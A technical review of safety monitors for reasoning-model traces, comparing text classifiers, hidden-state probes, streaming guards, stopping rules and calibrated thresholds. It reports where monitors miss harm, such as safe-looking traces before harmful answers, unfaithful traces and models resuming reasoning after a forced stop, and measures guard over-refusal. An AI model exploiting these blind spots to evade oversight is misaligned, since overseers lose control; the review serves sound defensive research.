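Suppose a user who wants to poison a neighbour asks how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products. In one trace, the model notes that some mixtures are toxic, recognises that the user wants to hurt someone and decides to refuse. In another, it lists which products to mix before deciding to refuse. A monitor that judges the trace itself should flag only the second, while one that predicts whether the answer will be harmful should flag neither, since both end in refusal. A crude text classifier may flag both because of their subject.

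A trace that looks safe can also precede a harmful answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small Qwen3 model responds to a request for prank-call ideas. The model planned in its trace to keep the ideas harmless, but its answer suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker in need of help, which WildGuard labelled harmful. Across seven models and two test sets, WildGuard labelled the trace safe and the answer harmful in 3% to 12% of replies. Its weak results on traces in Wu and colleagues' benchmark suggest that some of the traces it labelled safe were in fact harmful.

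Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, ran classifiers built to detect harmful text on reasoning traces and counted each flagged trace as a prediction of a harmful answer. The classifiers predicted poorly, with an F1 of about 52% for the model s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, and scoring each paragraph separately made almost no difference. A classifier can correctly flag a harmful trace that ends in refusal and still count as wrong on this test, so the low score doesn't mean that the classifiers misjudged the traces.

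What a monitor should predict depends on whether anyone can read the trace or act on it before the answer. If no one can, predicting whether the answer will be harmful avoids halting traces that would have ended in refusal.

### Reading harm from hidden states

A linear probe takes the hidden state h at some token, multiplies each of its numbers by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability:

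p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the probe's weights w and constant b, and leaves the reasoning model unchanged. The probe learns to recognise harmful reasoning if the labels describe the trace, and to predict compliance if they describe the answer.

Chan and colleagues trained a probe on labels for the answer. They ran five open models on harmful requests from three benchmarks, cut each trace after every sentence and generated a new answer from each cut. An automatic judge marked the answers safe or unsafe, and the probe learned to predict that label from the hidden state at the end of the last sentence before the cut. Since every request was harmful, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a dangerous subject.

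For s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, the probe reached an F1 of 69.1%. GPT-4.1-nano, prompted to read the trace and predict the answer, scored 52.1%, and ModernBERT, a smaller text classifier trained for the task, scored 43.6%. Chan and colleagues treated safe answers as the positive class, so these figures measure how well each monitor predicts refusals and can't be compared with ReasoningShield's 91.8%.

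The probe also did better than people. Seven graduate students, some of whom had studied 100 labelled examples, predicted the outcomes of 60 traces. Those who had studied the examples did worse than the rest, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as trace length. GPT-4.1 received the same examples and also did worse than the probe.

However, the probe's lead partly depends on the measure. F1 describes performance at a single threshold. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, text classifiers matched the probe on a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (53.2% against 52.7%) and beat it on a distilled Llama model (61.1% against 54.2%). The evidence for hidden states is strongest for the s1.1 models.

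### From a moving score to a prediction

Applying a probe at every token gives a score that moves as the model reasons. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that a probe reading only the current token was too erratic to follow, with an average jump of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, between one token and the next. They steadied the score by pooling over all the tokens so far. A small network φ converts each hidden state into a shorter list of numbers. For each position in that list, the monitor keeps the highest value so far, then computes a score from those maxima:

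u(t) = max φ(h(i)) over all tokens i up to t

s(t) = w · u(t) + b

The monitor does this for about a dozen layers of the model and combines their scores into one probability, p(t). Some of the weights are negative, so p(t) can fall even though the maxima in u cannot.

The simplest prediction uses the probability at the last token of the trace. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It makes its prediction about the answer from 55 features that summarise the whole course of p(t), such as the average, the slope, the largest fall from a peak, the jump where the prompt ends and the trace begins, and the longest run above 0.7. The most useful features for predicting harmfulness described where p(t) settled at the end.

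The team compared both versions with three language models prompted to read the trace and predict whether the answer would be harmful. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The team trained the probes on WildGuardMix, so WildGuardTest resembles the training data, while Aegis, another safety dataset, tests whether the probes transfer.

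| Reasoning model | Best prompted model, WildGuardTest | Last probe score, WildGuardTest | Course of score, WildGuardTest | Last probe score, Aegis | Course of score, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.2% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 73.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 78.9% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8% | 95.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 81.0% |
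| Qwen3-32B | 87.8% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 72.0% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 75.0% | 86.2% | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.1% | 81.7% | 96.1% | 46.2% | 83.5% |

Tracking how the score changes during the reasoning helps most when the last score is a weak predictor. Over 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, it added 21.7 points on average when the last score had an AUROC below 70%. When that AUROC was above 80%, the average gain was zero, and in 14 cases the extra classifier did significantly worse. An operator who already has a good probe for familiar requests therefore gains little from the extra classifier, but it offers some protection when the requests change.

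The probes had two advantages over the prompted models in this comparison. The prompted models received only the trace, while the probes also used hidden states from the user's request. The probes were also trained on WildGuardMix, the collection that supplied the test requests.

Two results also suggest that the probes mostly recognise harmful requests rather than harmful reasoning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the probes in the table on labelled conversations inserted into a fixed template, without any reasoning traces. For the five Llama and Qwen models, these probes came within three points of probes trained on the models' actual behaviour. The classifier that uses how the score changes over the trace already had an average AUROC of 90.6% with only the first 5% of the trace, compared with 94.4% for the whole trace. WildGuardTest mixes harmful and harmless requests, so these probes,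 like Yin and colleagues' probe, may be able to score well by detecting a harmful subject.

The 508 replies in which a harmful answer followed a safe-looking trace are a harder test. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of safe answers, the probes caught 38.4% of these replies using the last score and 42.1% using the course of the score, a difference that was not statistically significant. The probes therefore detect some harm that is hard to find in the text, but miss more than half of it.

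### Choosing between text and hidden states

| | Trained text classifier | Prompted language model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the trace | 91.8% F1 (ReasoningShield-3B) | 87.8% F1 (GPT-4o) | Macro F1 above 0.85 on single sentences |
| Predicting the answer, s1.1-7B | 51.8% F1 | 52.1% F1 (GPT-4.1-nano) | 69.1% F1 |
| Time per trace | 0.2 to 5.8 seconds | 55 seconds (Qwen2.5-72B, with written analysis) | Very little |
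| Access needed | Text of the trace | Text of the trace | Hidden states |
| New training for each reasoning model | Usually not | No | Yes |

The figures for judging the trace come from different tests, and the probe figure is Kakkar and colleagues' score for separating harmful sentences from harmless ones. No study here compares ReasoningShield with a probe on the same traces and labels. The evidence for judging traces is stronger for a specialised text classifier, while the evidence for probes is mainly about predicting answers.

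Probes take less compute to run than separate guard models. A guard needs its own processors and delays every request. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, and its formula for the total delay adds the time to send text over the network. A probe reuses numbers that the reasoning model has already computed, which is why *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) links probes to proposals for misuse detection that needs little compute. Training a probe can also take little data and compute. Chan and colleagues' probe worked with as few as 50 examples, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained theirs for Qwen3-8B in 1.6 GPU-hours.

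But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model through an API rarely has. Such a business can still run a text monitor if the API returns the trace. A text monitor can also explain its judgement. Human reviewers found relevant evidence in ReasoningShield-3B's analysis for 89.2% of 120 risky traces. A probe outputs only a number, so a false alarm is harder to diagnose, and a person reviewing a halt would still have to read the trace.

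Text monitors depend on the trace reflecting what drives the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested this with misleading hints in open models. In 11.8% of cases, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint's influence, so a text monitor would have nothing to detect. The paper suggests monitoring hidden states may help in such cases.

Probes might also help when a trace is too garbled to read. Chan and colleagues didn't test this, because the thousands of traces they inspected were all in coherent English.

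## When should a monitor stop the model?

An operator needs a rule for when a monitor's scores should stop the model, and a streaming monitor has to apply that rule to unfinished text. Stopping at the first suspicious word prevents the most harm but relies on the least evidence, since the next sentence might have been a refusal. Most tests of stopping rules use ordinary answers, so their results may not apply to reasoning traces.

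### Counting harmful tokens

A guard that works well on finished text can do badly on unfinished text. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to classify complete answers, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. When they applied this kind of guard to an answer after each new token, it wrongly flagged 36.8%. Repeated checks can't be the main cause, because a guard of the same size that they trained for unfinished text also checked every token and flagged only 2.3%.

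That guard is the Streaming Content Monitor, or SCM. It was trained on about 29,000 word-labelled answers. A language model first marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. A rule then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, and all other words as harmless. During training, SCM also judged each complete answer, with a penalty for rating an answer harmful without finding a harmful token in it. This was meant to make each token's score reflect where the answer is heading.

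SCM gives token i a score cᵢ between 0 and 1 and counts the token as harmful if the score is at least θ. Under the delay-k rule, the software stops the model at the first token t for which

(number of tokens i ≤ t with cᵢ ≥ θ) ≥ k

With k = 1, a single harmful token triggers the stop. With k = 3, the first two get through and the third triggers it. The harmful tokens don't have to be consecutive, and the count never goes down.

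Raising k reduces false alarms but lets more harmful answers through. Across the values that Li and colleagues tried, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Since 44% of the answers in their dataset are harmful, this means false alarms fell from roughly 15% of harmless answers to 1.5%. The share of harmful answers missed rose from about 1% to 9%. They suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where wrong stops would annoy people.

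SCM stopped the model after an average of 18% of a harmful answer's tokens. It may stop this early partly because it also receives the user's prompt. In the dataset, nearly 99% of harmful answers followed a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of harmless answers, so a guard could do well by raising its estimate of harm before the answer starts.

A value of k that suits answers may also be too low for traces. Suppose k is 3 and SCM wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, at random. It would stop about 1.4% of harmless 500-token texts, but 58% of harmless 3,000-token texts. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figures would differ, but a count that never resets will always make false stops more likely in longer texts. Counting only the flagged tokens among the latest few hundred would reduce the problem.

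### Two classification heads

Stream Qwen3Guard uses a different rule, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* by Qwen (2025), Alibaba's language model team. The guard is a Qwen3 model with two classification heads, small output layers that turn the model's last hidden state into labels. One head classifies the user's prompt once, at its final token, and the other classifies every token of the response as it arrives. Each head gives a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. An operator can treat "controversial" as unsafe in a strict service and as safe in a permissive one.

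To train the response head, Qwen marked the token where harm begins in each example. That token had to pass two tests. First, several language models continued the text from that token, and at least 85% of the completed responses had to be unsafe or controversial. Second, a large language model that saw only the text up to that point had to classify it as unsafe. The second test is necessary because some models will continue almost any opening in a harmful way, so the first test alone would flag harmless early tokens.

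When the guard runs, it flags a response only if it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial. This filters out isolated mistakes. Unlike SCM's count, the guard's count restarts after every safe token. The rule is less effective at preventing false alarms when a harmless sentence contains an alarming phrase of several words.

Qwen compared the streaming guard with a version that waits for the full text. The averages below cover seven English test sets, using whichever treatment of "controversial" worked better on each. One set consists of reasoning traces and responses labelled by people. Its scores also appear separately, with "controversial" treated as unsafe.

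| Size of guard | Full text, average F1 | Streaming, average F1 | Full text, thinking set F1 | Streaming, thinking set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 82.0% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| 4 billion | 83.7% | 81.8% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 billion | 83.9% | 81.1% | 84.0% | 83.6% |

Streaming lowers F1 by two or three points on average and by very little on thinking text, at least for the larger guards. But a flag anywhere in the text counts fully towards F1, even if the user has already read the instructions. To measure timing, Qwen asked people to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 answers and in 569 responses that included thinking. On the answers, the guard's first flag fell inside the marked sentence 86.0% of the time. For responses with thinking, Qwen reports a looser measure, detection within 128 tokens, which the guard achieved in only 66.8% of cases.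 A model can write around 100 English words in 128 tokens, enough for several steps of a method. The guard therefore recognises harmful thinking about as well as harmful answers, but takes longer to do so.

### Stopping before the harm begins

A guard can also stop the model too early. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses whose unsafe passages were easy to locate. They recorded where each guard would have stopped the model, as a fraction of the response's length. SCM and the 8-billion-parameter Stream Qwen3Guard both tended to stop it well before the marked token, with many stops near the start of the response. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the guards reacting to single keywords rather than to what the text means in context.

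This seems to conflict with Qwen's 86%, but the two tests count early flags differently. If a monitor flags the third word of a sentence whose tenth word is harmful, Qwen counts a hit, while Fang and colleagues count an early stop. The tests also used different responses. These differences could explain small gaps, but probably not a large group of stops near the beginning.

Stopping a harmful response early does no damage in itself, and the user sees less of the text. But a guard that stops a response before any harmful content appears must be reacting to the subject, the prompt or a keyword, all of which also occur in harmless conversations. For example, the nurse's question about false positives on a drug test has the same subject and many of the same words as the request for ways to cheat.

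NExT-Guard, Fang and colleagues' own guard, fired at about the same points as the human marks. It needs no token labels. It takes a guard built for finished text and uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many separate features, to find the features that best distinguish unsafe texts from safe ones. Each token's score is a weighted sum of about 32 such features. However, the comparison shows only that the overall spread of stopping points matches, so the guard could still be early on some responses and late on others. NExT-Guard averaged 84.3% F1 on three sets of responses, against 77.0% for the best other streaming guard, but nearly all of that lead came from one set, and it did worse on another.

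*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attributes wrong stops to missing context. A streaming guard may block a response at the word "overdose" even though the rest of the sentence would have explained how to prevent one. The paper adds a second check that runs only when the guard flags the text. This checker predicts a summary of what the model is about to write, reasons about the text together with that prediction, and classifies the text as safe or unsafe. The software stops the model only if both the guard and the checker classify the text as unsafe.

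They built FreoStream on the smallest Stream Qwen3Guard and tested it on four collections of harmless requests that look harmful, and on attacks of four kinds:

| Protected model | Guard | Over-refusal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stream Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 28.37% | 17.18% |
| GPT-4o | FreoStream without the second check | 28.71% | 12.03% |
| GPT-4o | FreoStream | 7.20% | 12.51% |
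| DeepSeek-R1 | Stream Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 19.38% | 8.60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FreoStream without the second check | 20.87% | 6.46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FreoStream | 9.37% | 6.35% |

The middle rows show that the second check caused the drop in over-refusal. For GPT-4o, it removed three-quarters of the wrong refusals and let through about half a percentage point more attacks. The lower attack success comes from extra training of the streaming guard itself.

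The second check increases exposure to harmful content, because the model keeps writing while the checker runs, and the checker may itself write up to 1,024 tokens. The approach also needs adapting for traces that users can read, because a predicted refusal is a poor reason to cancel a stop when the trace already contains a harmful method.

### Small error rates, many conversations

Over-refusal tests don't show how many wrong stops a service would make in ordinary use, where harm is rare. As an illustration, take 1 million conversations, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a monitor that detects 95% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

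- correct stops: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- wrong stops: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990

About 91% of the stops are mistakes, even though the monitor is more accurate than most of those tested above. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half the stops to be correct.

This calculation assumes one verdict per conversation, whereas a streaming monitor gives many. For a second illustration, suppose that a monitor checks a harmless trace at 200 steps and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it stops the trace is

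1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

That matches the earlier figure for 20 steps at 1% each, so checking ten times as often cancels out a tenfold improvement in the monitor. Over the 999,000 harmless conversations in the first illustration, an 18% rate means about 181,000 wrong stops. To keep the rate at 1% per trace, the monitor's false-alarm chance would have to be only about 0.005% per step.

In practice the errors are not independent. Neighbouring steps share a subject, and a monitor that wrongly flags one will often flag the next, so it would stop fewer than 18% of harmless traces. How many fewer depends on the monitor and the model. It is safest to measure false alarms per trace and set the threshold from that.

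### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

The CRC Monitor, from *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), uses a rule with a statistical guarantee to decide when to stop the model. It works with any monitor that gives a safety score at each step, with low scores meaning danger. It stops the model at the first step where the score falls below a fixed threshold λ. The method sets λ by conformal risk control (CRC).

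The operator collects n harmless texts and runs the monitor on them. For each candidate λ, let m(λ) be the number of texts that the monitor would stop at any step. If the operator will accept a false-alarm rate of ε, the method picks the largest λ for which

(m(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The 1 added to the numerator provides a safety margin by counting the next harmless text as a false alarm. With 999 harmless texts and a 1% target, λ is set to the highest value that stops no more than 9 of them. A 1% target needs at least 99 harmless texts, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. With fewer, no threshold meets the target, and the monitor can never stop anything. Because m counts whole texts, the method accounts for repeated checks within a text without assuming that errors are independent.

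The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a rate above ε. Schirmer and colleagues offer a stricter version that keeps the rate below ε with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This version requires a more conservative threshold and usually more data. Both versions assume that future harmless texts resemble the calibration texts.

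A limit on false alarms does not ensure that the monitor detects much, because calibration cannot make up for a weak score. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives results for a limit of 20%. The CRC Monitor detected about 99.5% of harmful answers in SCM's own dataset when a version of SCM supplied the scores, but only 32% of conversations from a collection of attacks by human testers when Llama Guard supplied them. A more complex method called e-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores, detected 54% of those conversations, but it raised the alarm on average 55% of the way through, compared with 26% for the CRC Monitor. A 20% limit is far too loose for a public service, since it would allow nearly 200,000 wrong stops in the first illustration.

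The same method can instead limit the share of harmful texts that the monitor misses, but this causes more false alarms. This limit is harder to guarantee than one on false alarms because attackers, unlike harmless users, have a reason to make their requests differ from the calibration set. A new kind of attack can push the rate of missed harm well above the limit.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, tested calibrated thresholds on reasoning traces, though for a different problem. They wanted to stop models that reason at length about ill-posed questions, such as a maths problem with a necessary number missing. Their monitor looks for 102 phrases that express uncertainty, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens it computes the density of these phrases, which is their number divided by the length of the trace so far. For each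 of n calibration traces on well-posed questions, the method records the highest density at any check. It then sorts these maxima and uses the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the accepted rate of false stops and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new well-posed question resembles the old ones, its own maximum is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. This is essentially the CRC rule with the signs reversed, since both base the threshold on the most suspicious moment in each harmless trace. Neither needs examples of what it is supposed to catch, which would be useful for harmful reasoning, where examples are harder to collect.

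Xie and colleagues also tried a rule that models the gaps between uncertain phrases and corrects for repeated checks with the Šidák formula. If the monitor makes χ checks, the formula allows each one a false-alarm rate of

α′ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/χ)

For 200 checks and α = 1%, this gives the 0.005% from the second illustration. The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but they are not, so it tends to be stricter than necessary.

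They calibrated on grade-school maths and tested on four other question sets to see what happens when the assumption that the questions are similar fails. The results below are for Qwen3-14B and compare the phrase-density rule with a linear probe, whose threshold they set from the probe's maximum score on each calibration trace.

| Test set | False stops, phrases | False stops, probe | Ill-posed questions caught, phrases | Ill-posed questions caught, probe |
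|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC, much like the calibration set | 4.0% | 6.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| UMWP | 6.6% | 2.6% | 68.9% | 68.0% |
| MiP | 5.8% | 40.4% | 82.7% | 94.2% |
| MMLU mathematics | 6.0% | 40.6% | 86.5% | 95.5% |

The probe worked well on questions like those it was calibrated on, but it stopped 40% of valid reasoning on two less familiar sets. Xie and colleagues suggest that hidden states mix many kinds of information, and that the probe relied on some that was unrelated to missing premises. A probe for harm could fail in the same way if an operator calibrated it on general conversation and then opened the service to nurses. The guarantee would still be mathematically correct for conversations like those used in calibration, but it would not cover the new mix. Operators therefore need to recalibrate when their users or the reasoning model change, and to keep measuring false alarms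 in between.

### Monitors that reason before judging

Some monitors, such as ReasoningShield, write an analysis before giving a verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that this kind of reasoning improves accuracy overall but usually makes a monitor worse at very low false-alarm rates, which are needed to keep wrong stops rare. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and ran it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But with the threshold set to keep false alarms within 1%, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. Larger models without special training for the task showed the same pattern.

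The cause is overconfidence. A threshold can screen out a false alarm only if the false alarm scores lower than real cases. Without reasoning, the model gave many of its mistakes middling scores, but reasoning pushed its scores towards certainty whether it was right or wrong. In one example, a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The model initially gave a 9% probability that the request was unsafe. As it wrote about scams and vulnerable viewers, the probability rose to 99%, which is too high for any usable threshold to separate the mistake from a real threat.

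Chegini and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the monitor to answer "unsafe" only when it was at least 90% certain helped the reasoning mode considerably, but the mode without reasoning generally stayed ahead. Asking the monitor to state its confidence as a number worked badly, and on several datasets it caught nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate. Averaging the scores from both modes worked best, a result they report for the related task of detecting answers that their source documents do not support. The average caught 58.0% of these cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with reasoning, and kept the higher accuracy of the two modes.

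These tests show why overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a monitor, but they used prompts and finished answers, so they don't show how well a reasoning monitor would work on an unfinished trace. How well a monitor ranks harmful texts above harmless ones is also a poor guide. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points to PrefixGuard, a monitor for AI agents, as evidence that good ranking doesn't guarantee useful first alerts when false alarms must be rare. In the first illustration, a monitor that caught 40% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate would make 400 correct stops and 9,990 wrong ones.

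FreoStream's success is consistent with these results because its reasoning step can only cancel stops proposed by the streaming guard. An overconfident "unsafe" verdict therefore adds no false alarms to the guard's own, though an overconfident "safe" verdict could still let harm through. For a monitor that must rarely interrupt harmless work, the evidence favours a fast classifier with a threshold calibrated on whole traces, with reasoning used only to check the stops the classifier proposes.

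## Does closing the thinking block end the reasoning?

Once a monitor's score crosses the threshold, the software can halt the model in three ways. It can end the request, or it can insert the end-of-thinking token and let the model answer. It can also insert that token and the opening words of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but", and let the model finish the sentence. Inserting the token works only if it has the same effect as one the model generates itself, and it often doesn't on maths and science questions.

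### What stays in the context

After the request ends, the harmful passage matters again only if the application includes the trace in the conversation history it sends with the user's next message.

When the software inserts the end-of-thinking token, the user's prompt and everything the model wrote before the halt stay in the context. In the drug-test example, the methods of cheating are still there when the model writes its answer. Adding the opening of a refusal also leaves the passage in place, but the model then has to continue from those words. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes a similar technique for saving computation, "budget forcing", which appends the end-of-thinking token and the words "Final Answer:" when a model reaches its token limit.

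The passage can shape the answer through attention, which lets each new token draw information from earlier ones. The tokens that close a trace are nearly identical across traces, so the late drop in refusal that Yin and colleagues found must depend on the text before those tokens. The team traced the drop to a small set of attention heads. Disabling these heads reduced attack success to below 10% in poorly aligned models.

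After a harmful passage in its reasoning, a model can still refuse, but it can also carry the same framing into its answer. *Chain of Risk* describes one reply that did this. Halting the reasoning partway through a method also cuts off any later sentences in which the model would have reconsidered. Rollback deletes the harmful passage first, so that it isn't the last thing the model reads before answering.

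Cutting a trace short can itself make refusal more likely. Ri and colleagues found that earlier cuts tended to produce more refusals in every model except gpt-oss-20b, consistent with their results from switching reasoning off. Yin and colleagues also got more refusals when they clipped the thinking and inserted the end-of-thinking token. Neither group timed its cuts to when harmful text appeared, as a monitor would.

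### Reasoning that continues in the answer

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested whether inserting an end-of-thinking token ends the reasoning. They ran four models on 2,087 questions from four mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024) and one graduate-level science benchmark (GPQA-Diamond).

Two early-exit methods, DEER and DynaSoR, determined when to insert the token that closes the thinking block. Both save computation by stopping a model that has probably found its answer. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer when it writes "Wait" and exits if the model's confidence in that answer is above 95%. DynaSoR prompts for an answer every 256 tokens and exits after three matching answers in a row. If neither condition was met before the thinking budget ran out, the software inserted the token at that point.

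Sometimes the model went on reasoning after the inserted token and wrote a second end-of-thinking token before answering. Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination. The table shows how often this second token appeared, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | DEER, all questions | DynaSoR, all questions | DEER, early exits only | DynaSoR, early exits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
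| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% | 22.1% | 43.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% | 45.6% | 24.7% |

The figures for all questions include cases in which the model ended its own thinking, and a second end-of-thinking token never appeared in those. A monitor that closes the block always inserts the token, so the figures for early exits are the better guide to what would happen with a monitor. The two 14-billion-parameter models differ widely, so size alone can't explain the effect, and training probably matters too.

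The rate also depends on how much of the trace is missing. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on MATH-500, it was low when the early exit removed less than a fifth of the reasoning the model would otherwise have written, and rose to about 40% when the exit removed 90% to 100%. This is a problem for safety monitoring, because a monitor prevents the most harm when it halts the model early, which removes most of the trace.

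The text before the second end-of-thinking token looks like reasoning rather than a long-winded answer. With DEER on AIME, R1-Distill-14B wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before this second token and 463 after it. The text before it contained a median of 22 uses of "Wait", and the text after it contained none. Across this model's early exits with DEER, the text before the second token also tended to be longer when the exit had cut more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67). The model seems to resume much of the reasoning that the early exit was meant to skip.

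Some of this continued reasoning contains no second end-of-thinking token, so software that looks only for that token would miss it. With DEER, 29 answers from R1-Distill-1.5B contained "Wait", but none of them contained a second token. Twenty of the 29 ran to the length limit. The low rates for this model are therefore weak evidence that its reasoning stopped cleanly.

Models can also reason in the answer when the thinking block is empty from the start. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, still wrote phrases such as "wait" in the visible text. Further training can make this more common. According to *Thinking Leakage* (2026), several groups that trained models in their no-thinking mode found that the models often kept reasoning in the answer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) concludes that reinforcement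 learning can move the boundary between the two modes even if all the training is in one mode. An operator would therefore need to repeat any test of the inserted token after retraining the model.

### Adding attention to the inserted token

Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens paid too little attention to the inserted one. To test this, they increased that attention artificially. At each step of the answer, a model gives every earlier token j a score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

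aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The test adds a constant α to the score of the inserted token and leaves the other scores alone. If the token's weight was a, it becomes

a′ = a·exp(α) / (1 − a + a·exp(α))

For example, a token with 1% of the attention would get about 7% with α = 2 and 36% with α = 4. The change applies in every layer and every attention head, but only while the model writes its answer, so the trace stays the same.

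With α = 4, the share of R1-Distill-14B's answers with a second end-of-thinking token fell from 16.3% to 3.8% under DEER and from 28.4% to 13.0% under DynaSoR. Adding the constant to the token that opens the thinking block, or to the token ten places before the inserted one, did not clearly reduce the share. Adding it to the token immediately before the inserted one increased the share. The benefit therefore comes specifically from attention to the end-of-thinking token.

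Koh and colleagues also tried simpler changes on the same DEER traces:

| Change, R1-Distill-14B | Second token | Accuracy | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 73.3% | 1,252 |
| More attention (α = 4) | 3.8% | 75.1% | 667 |
| Less attention (α = −4) | 13.3% | 71.2% | 1,658 |
| Two end-of-thinking tokens inserted | 4.4% | 73.3% | 761 |
| Sentence announcing the final answer, before the token | 0.1% | 74.6% | 444 |
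| Start of a boxed answer, after the token | 1.6% | 74.2% | 136 |
| Second token blocked | 0.0% | 69.4% | 2,189 |

Blocking the second token made the answers longer and less accurate, so it removed the visible sign of the problem without ending the reasoning. Reducing attention also made the answers longer, although second tokens became slightly rarer.

These results show that attention to the end-of-thinking token affects whether the model moves on to its answer. They don't show that low attention caused the original failures, and it can't be the whole cause. In QwQ-32B, with α = 2, the rate under DEER fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. This model also wrote another end-of-thinking token in 60.3% of its answers when it started with an empty thinking block, which Koh and colleagues attribute to a pattern learned in training.

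The average accuracy in the table does not show the drop among answers that had originally contained a second token. With α = 4, accuracy on these fell from 91.9% to 79.8% for 99 MATH-500 questions and from 84.1% to 68.2% for 44 GSM8K questions. It did not change on AMC or AIME, which had only 17 such questions in total. According to Koh and colleagues, the continued reasoning had partly made up for what the early exit removed, so the model had to answer from incomplete work when the extra attention suppressed it.

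The two rows that add words may be the most useful for safety. Both additions nearly eliminated second tokens without lowering average accuracy, which suggests that a few opening words can end the reasoning when the token alone often fails to. That favours inserting the start of a refusal along with the token. But the words in these tests led towards an answer that the model was already working towards, whereas a refusal may go against what it was about to write.

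### Closing the block on harmful requests

Koh and colleagues tested only maths and science questions, so any effect on harmful requests is an inference. The effect could be weaker, because a refusal needs no calculation and so may leave the model less unfinished work to resume. It could also be stronger, because second tokens were more common when the trial answer at the exit was wrong, which suggests that incomplete reasoning makes the model more likely to continue. A monitor that halts the model halfway through a harmful method leaves that reasoning incomplete. If the model then resumes the method, it does so in the part of the reply that applications normally show to users.

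Monitoring of Thought uses the end-of-thinking token to stop unsafe reasoning. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check each request before the model began to think. If the request was unsafe, the software inserted an empty thinking block, much as the methods ZeroThink and LessThink skip or shorten thinking. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini read the trace every 200 tokens and answered yes or no to whether it had become risky. After a yes, the software inserted the end-of-thinking token and the model wrote its own answer.

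They tested it on four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests, without and with the monitor:

| Model size | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 81.5% → 1.9% | 86.0% → 10.0% | 44% → 6% |
| 7 billion | 54.6% → 1.0% | 63.0% → 6.0% | 52% → 8% |
| 14 billion | 38.7% → 0.0% | 46.5% → 2.0% | 46% → 5% |
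| 32 billion | 34.5% → 0.3% | 46.0% → 4.0% | 41% → 3% |

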